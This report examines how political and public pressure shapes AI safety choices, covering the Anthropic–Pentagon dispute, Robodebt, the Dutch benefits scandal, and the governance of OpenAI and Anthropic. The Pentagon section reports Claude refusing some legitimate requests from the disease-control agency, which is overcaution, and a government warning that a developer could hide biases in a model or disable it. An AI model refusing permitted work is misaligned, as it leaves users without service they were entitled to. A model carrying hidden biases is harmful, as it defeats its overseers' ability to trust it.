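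Without outside pressure, the company would spend $4 million on the tests and prevent 16 units of harm. After a scandal, it raises its budget to $10 million but now wants approval, so it pays for the council and the warning, which together prevent only 6 units. The same $10 million could have paid for the monitoring and the tests, preventing 46 units.

Without pressure, however, the company might have spent nothing on safety, in which case even the council and the warning would be an improvement. If the scandal raised its budget to $20 million, it could afford all four measures and prevent 52 units of harm. Whether pressure helps therefore depends on what the developer would otherwise have done and how much the pressure adds to its budget.

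Outside pressure has probably led AI companies to introduce some protections sooner. OpenAI added privacy options after Italy blocked ChatGPT, and it announced parental controls within days of the Raine family's lawsuit. Character.AI published new protections for minors in the same week that Garcia sued the company. The companies may already have been working on some of these measures, so the timing does not prove that pressure caused them.

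California's law shows how visible measures can differ from useful ones. An inspector can easily check whether a chatbot reminds users every three hours that it is software, but a teenager can know this and still depend on it. How well a chatbot responds to someone in danger is harder to check and probably matters more.

Redwood still sees a role for outside pressure on developers, and expects that much of the reduction in risk may come from groups whose priorities differ from its own. It suggests either directing public concern towards useful measures or campaigning for specific actions that outsiders can verify. Redwood doubts that a legal limit on total risk would work, although in theory it would let developers meet the limit in the cheapest way. It expects the real risk to be so high that a government which believed the figures would take far more drastic action. A developer could therefore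 stay within the limit only by producing an inaccurate estimate.

### Do developers gain from public fear?

Some critics think that AI companies encourage fear because it benefits them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI (human extinction or a similar catastrophe) and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that alarming predictions by well-known technology figures bring attention, political power and investment, and distract regulators from present harms, such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

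There is some evidence of a commercial motive behind AI companies' warnings about AI. Saying that a product might threaten humanity implies that it is very powerful, which could impress investors. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month Sam Altman also told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Large companies can obtain licences more easily than small rivals can.

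However, in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI would have had more reason to support the bill if fear simply helped large developers by bringing rules that burden their rivals. Many people who give the same warnings also have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Bareis and colleagues even count the investor Marc Andreessen among those who brought existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he has publicly attacked the idea that AI poses such a risk.

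A review of academic papers cannot show whether warnings about AI raise a company's income. To find out, researchers could compare investment and sales before and after prominent warnings, while accounting for new models released at the same time. Even if developers did profit, the warnings could still be true.

How fear of AI affects a company probably depends on what people fear. A prediction that AI will become immensely powerful may attract investors and talented staff, whereas a report that a chatbot harmed a child brings lawsuits, age checks and lost users. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to speak more freely about future catastrophes than about faults in the products they already sell.

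## Political exposure of AI companies and public agencies

Public fear often affects organisations through politicians, who can reward or punish them for what they do or say. AI developers depend on governments for contracts, export permissions and visas for their staff. Public agencies depend on ministers for their budgets, and officials can lose their jobs when a minister needs someone to blame.

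### Blame avoidance

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters have a negativity bias and react more strongly to losses than to gains. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reform gives 1,000 people $100 each and costs 100 others $500 each. The gains total $100,000 and the losses $50,000. But if voters feel a lost dollar two and a half times as strongly as a gained one, the losses matter as much to them as $125,000 in gains would, and the politician behind the reform loses support.

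Politicians try to avoid blame by keeping awkward issues off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing decisions to someone else or joining whichever side is winning. Weaver noted that they sometimes give up control of a decision even when keeping it would let them claim credit. For example, a law that raises pensions automatically with prices spares legislators a yearly vote. A computer system that decides who receives a benefit can offer officials similar protection.

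Avoiding blame may be a mistake even for a politician who cares only about popularity. In experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves found that people thought better of leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of leaders who deflected it. But the experiments were about what leaders say after a crisis, while much of Weaver's theory is about what politicians decide beforehand, when the safest course may be to avoid any action they could later be blamed for.

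### How often public managers protect themselves

In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) tried to measure how often public managers protect themselves at their organisation's expense. They studied a large German public administration with about 20,000 managers across six levels. Section heads received an invitation to take part and passed it down to the managers below them. Probably between 1,500 and 2,700 managers received it, and 950 took part.

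In the survey, a defensive decision was one in which a manager chose an option that protected the manager over the one that was best for the organisation. Managers reported how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four-fifths of the managers reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

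One manager described avoiding a conflict by keeping a senior colleague, despite being fairly sure that the colleague would harm the team. Parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the examples and giving in to superiors for 19%. Few managers mentioned fear of legal consequences, which is a main reason doctors make defensive decisions.

About a third of the managers said that the elected local government directly influenced their work, but they did not report more defensive decisions than the other managers. The managers cited politics in 14% of their explanations of why people decide defensively but in only 9% of their actual examples of defensive decisions, so Artinger and colleagues suspected that some managers were using politics as a scapegoat. However, political pressure can also reach a manager through a superior, and a question about direct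 influence would not measure that.

Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams looked for the causes of a failure instead of a culprit (a correlation of −0.31). The survey cannot show which came first, because managers who protect themselves may also create teams that look for culprits. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of cause in *Coping with uncertainty*, a later experiment that gave 315 managers invented scenarios. They found more defensive decisions when people felt unsafe speaking up and their leader also lacked authenticity. They estimated that defensive decisions made the organisation miss opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue.

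The survey relied on managers' own reports, and a decision with a small defensive component counted the same as a thoroughly bad one. Managers who feared the results may not have passed on the invitation, so the true figures could be higher.

### How government power reaches a safety decision

A government can influence an AI company's safety choices without passing a law. It can cancel a contract, restrict exports, open an investigation or attack the company in public. Suppose a developer's safety team proposes barring a new model from police work. The sales team says a ministry wants to buy the model for that purpose, and the policy team warns that the same ministry is reviewing the company's merger. The chief executive has to weigh the proposal against the contract and the merger, although neither affects how dangerous the model is.

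The best-documented case of this kind began with two sentences in a military contract.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and surveillance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

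Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably without human supervision. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be dangerous.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic had three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

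Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Donald Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal letter arrived on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's case against the company, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

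The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic was a far greater threat, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft work for the Pentagon and supply Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic replied that the Secretary had no authority to restrict companies' dealings with it outside their military contracts.

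### The government's case

The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove the head of a software company. On this view, Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and a supplier that adds its own limits takes over part of that decision. According to the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon said it wanted neither of the disputed uses, so its objection was to the supplier having a say. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over it.

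Limits can also cause practical problems in an emergency. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

Michael also argued in his memorandum that no buyer can fully inspect a language model, so the military has to trust whoever trained it. He warned that a hostile developer could hide biases in the model, or disable or alter it during a war. The government also pointed to an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Even a well-meaning developer can train a model to refuse things that a government user legitimately needs.

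Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, put the point more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain about what they can rely on.

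### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled on most of the case on August 27. She found little support for the technical argument. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the military, the company cannot see, change or switch it off, and the department tests each new version before using it. The disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to the military operation.

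The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hidden. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for its criticism. She also found that it had broken the law on supply-chain designations and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. But she agreed that the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was likely to appeal.

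Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explains that the Pentagon had also designated the company under a second law. Challenges to that designation go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the government on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

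The wording of the two laws helps explain the different results. The older law covers sabotage by "an adversary", whereas the 2018 law that the appeals court applied covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals court had also shown reluctance to interfere during a war in April, when it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

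On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key terms when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

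For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems but may not forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. Keeping Claude out is easy to defend, because any customer may refuse a supplier's terms. The power to restrict contractors' unrelated business would let a government endanger a whole company over one clause in a contract. It also had little to do with the danger Amodei described. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were unsafe.

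Anthropic kept its limits, so the pressure failed here, but other developers could see what might happen to them if they refused. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump attacked Anthropic. Sam Altman said it contained similar principles on surveillance and the use of force, while Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". The published record does not show whether the threat to Anthropic affected the terms OpenAI accepted.

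### Export controls in June

In June 2026 the government penalised Anthropic again, this time because it considered the company's safeguards too weak. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took them offline, according to The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down*. Semafor reported that the White House feared people could get around Fable 5's guardrails and that Anthropic had dismissed the concern. The company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order.

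If the White House was right about the guardrails, the order was the kind of pressure that can correct an externality, because it penalised the company financially for selling weak safeguards. But Hegseth presented the order as a continuation of the earlier quarrel. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have removed Anthropic. By then, the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers' models and said it would no longer depend on a single provider.

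Law360's *Anthropic Export Controls Stir Fear Of Unforeseen Sanctions* described the order as a warning to other technology companies and noted the lack of industry-wide guidance. A penalty works best when companies know in advance what will trigger it. A developer that cannot tell whether the government objects to its safeguards or to its politics may spend money on lobbyists even when better safeguards would resolve the objection.

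### What Anthropic warned investors about

The export controls were no longer in force when Anthropic published its prospectus in October, but the company listed their return as one of its political risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several others, including an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in contracts or staff visas. Anthropic wrote that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to Nolan, the company also expected that the Pentagon dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection, however the courts ruled.

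This risk had already materialised, unlike many of those listed in a prospectus. Anthropic also said it had backed political groups and would continue to do so.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. Regulators naturally act on the information they have, but if reporting a fault leads to an investigation and staying quiet does not, companies will report fewer faults. Aviation authorities deal with the same problem by promising pilots who report their own mistakes some protection from punishment.

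Lansing is more suspicious of Anthropic's motives. She notes that the company endorsed a weaker California safety law after opposing a stronger bill, and was quietly offering Congress its own bill. She thinks it wants to keep its influence over regulation. Her view is compatible with the warning to investors, because a company can take a real political risk to shape rules in its favour.

### Pressure for more safety

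AI companies in the United States also face political and legal pressure for doing too little about safety. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to stop further development of the most advanced models. By December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted that Democrats were responding to growing public discontent with AI and could win back Congress.

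The White House had spent most of the previous two years opposing AI regulation. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

President Trump's position on AI became less clear in the autumn of 2026. On September 14 he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. That month he also mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel", but had a private dinner with him, where they reportedly discussed regulation. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November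 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

A company planning a model for the following spring would struggle to tell from these statements which safety measures the government would welcome, even though the statements do not strictly contradict each other. A president can want some guardrails while disliking detailed regulation and thinking talk of extinction is absurd.

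### When the penalty may change direction

In this invented example, a developer is deciding whether to promise publicly that it will never sell its models for a certain military use. The government might punish companies that set such limits, or a new majority might punish companies that do not, and the developer thinks the two are equally likely.

| Company's policy | Cost if the government punishes caution | Cost if it punishes laxity | Average cost |
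|---|---|---|---|
| A firm public limit | $400 million | $0 | $200 million |
| No limit | $0 | $400 million | $200 million |
| A vague policy it can rewrite | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |

Setting a firm limit and having none carry the same political risk on average, but a vague policy costs the company $150 million less than either, which gives it a reason to be vague. It would choose the firm limit only if the other benefits, such as attracting staff or customers, were worth at least $150 million more to it than those of the vague policy. If the company knew that the government would punish laxity for years to come, the firm limit would be the cheapest policy.

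Political uncertainty therefore has no consistent effect on how safely companies act. It discourages them from making commitments, because commitments are hard to reverse. It also encourages them to change what they say rather than what they do whenever politicians react to statements and cannot easily check conduct.

Anthropic set a firm limit in its dispute with the Pentagon and kept to it under threat. Semafor reported that the company's conflicts with Washington had mostly strengthened its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. Companies also try to influence the politics of AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation, while investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have given far more to a rival group that opposes strict state rules.

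### New names and abandoned pledges

Several organisations changed their AI principles or their names soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025. On February 4 Google removed from its AI principles a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It had made that pledge in 2018 after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project. Ten days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

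The timing suggests that Google was adapting to the new administration, but no published document shows that it changed its principles for that reason, and other causes are just as plausible. Google said that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should win. Defence contracts had also become more valuable, and its competitors had already loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November.

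The institutes are different because governments own them and gave public reasons for the changes. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the renamed institute would focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. *Wired* had reported in March that a new agreement for the American institute's outside partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". In both countries, politicians clearly changed the wording and some of the scope. It is less clear that Britain acted under American pressure, although it announced the change three days after Vance's speech. Both institutes also kept testing models for dangerous abilities, so their work changed less than their new names suggest.

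### Robodebt

Public agencies cannot turn down work from their government, so political pressure on them can be more direct than on companies. Such pressure shaped Australia's automated Robodebt scheme. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, questioned ministers and officials about the scheme in public and published its report in July 2023.

In early 2015 the new social services minister, Scott Morrison, said Australia needed a strong "welfare cop". The Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits, proposed to find more overpayments by comparing what recipients had reported with their tax records. That May the government announced savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from a package that included the scheme. It included the savings in the national budget before anyone had measured whether the method worked.

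The fault was in how the system calculated fortnightly income. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had totals for longer periods. The system divided the yearly total by 26, assuming that the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

For example, a student might earn A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then have no income for the other 16 and claim a benefit. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. The student is entitled to the full amount for all 16 fortnights and owes nothing. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 across the whole year, so the student appears to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to have been entitled to only A$200 of benefit. The system then bills the student for an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 16 fortnights, or A$6,400 in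 total.

Staff had sometimes used averaging before, but they could first ask employers for payroll records. The new system left recipients to find the evidence, and they might need payslips from several years earlier to prove that they did not owe the money. The department had investigated about 20,000 cases a year, whereas the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received internal legal advice that averaging did not fit the law. A briefing to Morrison in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later said it would not. The commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. He rejects that finding and says officials assured him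 the scheme was lawful.

Later warnings also had little effect. From 2017, members of a tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal published only decisions made on appeal, so few people learned of the rulings. In 2018 a law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version. When newspapers reported many complaints in early 2017, Alan Tudge, the minister then in charge, used information about individual recipients to discourage criticism. The commission called this an abuse of power.

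An official who stopped the scheme would have had to explain a budget shortfall and admit that the government had been collecting unlawful debts, but faced no immediate penalty for letting it continue. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after a recipient took it to the Federal Court and its chief lawyer advised that it would lose.

In 2021 Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement over the Robodebt scheme, covering about 433,000 people and at least A$1.76 billion of unlawful debts. The scheme had cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved, according to the royal commission's figures. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

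Some of this was honest error of the kind Vaughan found at NASA. Officials had averaged incomes in individual cases for years, and many thought the practice was normal. But that doesn't explain why departments left legal advice unfinished or, as the commission found, misled the Ombudsman who investigated the scheme. Those choices protected the institution at first but made the eventual damage to it much larger.

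### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare. In 2013 a television report showed Bulgarian gangs defrauding the benefits system, and members of parliament demanded a tougher approach. The tax authority, which paid the allowances, then treated tens of thousands of parents as suspected fraudsters, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many had to repay a full year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

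The Dutch authority also used a model that learned from earlier cases to choose which applications to check. It gave each application a risk score, and for several years one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff who received a high-risk case could not see why the model had selected it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also reports that the anti-fraud work had to recover enough money to pay for itself, which rewarded staff for demanding repayments whether or not the accusations were accurate.

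A parliamentary committee called the Dutch childcare benefits scandal an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, only two months before an election. Politicians had feared being blamed for fraud in 2013, but voters did not punish Rutte's party, the largest in government, for what followed, and it again won the most seats. The computer model explains only part of the harm, because the harsh rules also came from legislation and from judges who had upheld a strict reading of it for years.

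### What these cases mean for AI in government

Robodebt was simple automation, not AI. It compared two records and divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly earnings. A better system, with or without AI, might have detected uneven earnings and requested the missing details from employers. The government could have avoided the error with the technology it had in 2015.

A more advanced system would create the same incentives. A minister can announce savings on the day an agency buys the software, while people wrongly accused as a result may need years to prove their case. Automation also lets an agency repeat a mistake thousands of times before a court considers it. AI makes errors harder for the people affected to find. A Robodebt recipient who obtained the calculation could redo it and find the error, but a Dutch parent could not check a risk score that even the staff did not understand.

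An agency could have staff check a random sample of a system's decisions by hand before the government counts on any savings. For Robodebt, checking a few hundred old cases with complete payslips would have revealed the problem. This would have been easy to do in early 2015, but after the May budget anyone who proposed it would have put A$1.7 billion of announced savings at risk.

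## Boards, trusts and founders as guardians of a safety mission

Some for-profit companies have tried to protect themselves from outside pressure with a mission guardian, a person or body with the power to put the company's stated purpose ahead of investors' wishes. OpenAI has a non-profit foundation that appoints its directors. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its board, and its founders hold a special share that lets them outvote public shareholders. Both designs are meant mainly to protect the mission from investors.

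### Amoral drift

In their 2017 paper *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up social commitments over time, even when their shareholders care about them.

Suppose a company has a million shares worth $100 each. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to raise profits by polluting a river, which would do $30 million of damage. One shareholder minds damage to others half as much as a loss of her own, so she counts it as $15 million. If she owned the whole company, she would refuse the bid because she would gain only $10 million from it. But she owns 1,000 shares, and her decision has a one in 10,000 chance of settling the outcome. She would gain $10,000 by selling, and the expected damage counts as only $1,500 to her, so she sells, as do thousands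 of shareholders like her.

Managers who expect a takeover may start polluting before any bidder appears, to keep control. Hart and Zingales added that many directors believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so a company can drift towards putting profit first even without a bidder. Their remedies take power away from ordinary shareholders, for example by giving a founder extra votes or putting a board like a charity's in charge.

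*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI companies have guarded against shareholders but not against the researchers and large technology companies they depend on. Frontier developers pay scarce researchers partly in shares, and rely on the technology companies for money and computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They have as much reason to want profit as any shareholder, and taking away shareholders' votes does not stop them from leaving or withdrawing their support.

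### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance profit against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects, but the law does not specify how much weight to give each. A court will accept the directors' balance if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve.

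Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made a lawsuit much easier to bring, because 2% of a company worth $1 trillion is $20 billion, whereas $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares at the offering price. A person harmed by an AI model cannot sue on these grounds, however little weight the directors gave that person's interests.

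A charity could buy enough shares to sue, but it would probably lose unless the directors had been careless or had a conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that there have been very few such lawsuits, and that courts already give the directors of ordinary companies similar freedom.

In the release-or-test example, another month of testing cost the company $200 million and was worth $450 million to other people. The directors of a public benefit corporation could lawfully pay for the tests or release the model without them. They would have to report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company had served its public benefit. Anthropic plans to report every year, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from its trust.

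### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. It needed far more money than donors were giving, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The non-profit's board still controlled the whole organisation, and investors elected none of its members. OpenAI capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment and advised them to view it "in the spirit of a donation".

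On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the staff no detailed explanation and told Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, only shortly before the announcement.

No investor or employee could legally overrule OpenAI's directors. But nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. Some were loyal to him, and many distrusted a decision that nobody had explained to them. They also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion.

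Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible by offering jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to use much of its technology, so the staff could have continued their work there. The directors could have kept their seats, but they risked losing almost all of the company's staff. Within five days of dismissing Altman, they agreed to bring him back, and only one of the four directors responsible stayed on the board.

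This fits the superstakeholder argument closely, but it is less clear that the dispute was about safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts may be right, since directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety, even if they have no complaint about a particular product.

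### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. It announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who are responsible for protecting charities' assets. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation on October 28, 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, while staff and other investors held the rest. The new structure removed the caps on profits.

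The attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, let the restructuring go ahead on conditions that included these:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards or stop a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
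- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

The rule on safety questions is much stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which lets directors weigh a danger against profit. However, somebody has to decide what counts as a safety question. If managers shorten a test by two weeks to meet a launch date, they may regard this as a scheduling decision and never put it to the committee.

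Attorneys general can also enforce the terms on behalf of the public, which a victim or a worried citizen cannot do. They are elected in both states, so their interest in enforcing the terms may depend on how much voters care. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls Hershey planned to sell the chocolate company, and local people feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, and the trust abandoned it.

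Elon Musk, an early donor, challenged the structure in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, after former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). By June, nearly every director of the Foundation also sat on the board of the company it supervised.

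Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studies these arrangements, told Gioino that the directors were hardly more constrained than they had been in 2023. He thought they were unlikely to do anything drastic soon, but their successors might. OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, which Fried considered unimportant because the attorneys general still required the Foundation to attend to safety. He was more concerned about a future share listing, because OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if the structure lowered the price investors would pay.

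### Anthropic's trust

In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a special class of shares, Class T, with the power to elect a growing number of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's legal advisers, presents the trust as an addition to the public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation may pursue a mission, but shareholders normally elect them.

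Most trusts benefit particular people, who can sue a trustee for neglecting them. Anthropic's trust instead serves the company's own public purpose. The company and certain long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who damage the company, but have little reason to sue trustees who allow something profitable and unsafe.

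The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, had joined them, and said that the trustees hold no shares in the company. The others in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical knowledge of AI have to rely more on what the company or outside experts tell them.

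*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Anthropic's trustees act mainly by choosing directors and do not run the company or set its strategy. They also receive advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The Trust has been slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. The *Harvard Law Review* calculated that it should have been able to elect a majority of the board by 2025 at the latest. A fourth Trust director, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, joined the seven-seat board only in April 2026. Another, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that his seat was still empty in early October.

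The empty seat left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. The Trust's directors had held a majority for only a few weeks before the seat became empty, and they could not have outvoted the other directors at any other time.

### The founders' special share

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the company prepared to list its shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The listing made them a second centre of control. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus.

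| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
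| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Between them, the Trust and the founders can choose every director. The seven founders own about a tenth of the company's shares but have a far greater share of the power in general votes. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities cannot revoke, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

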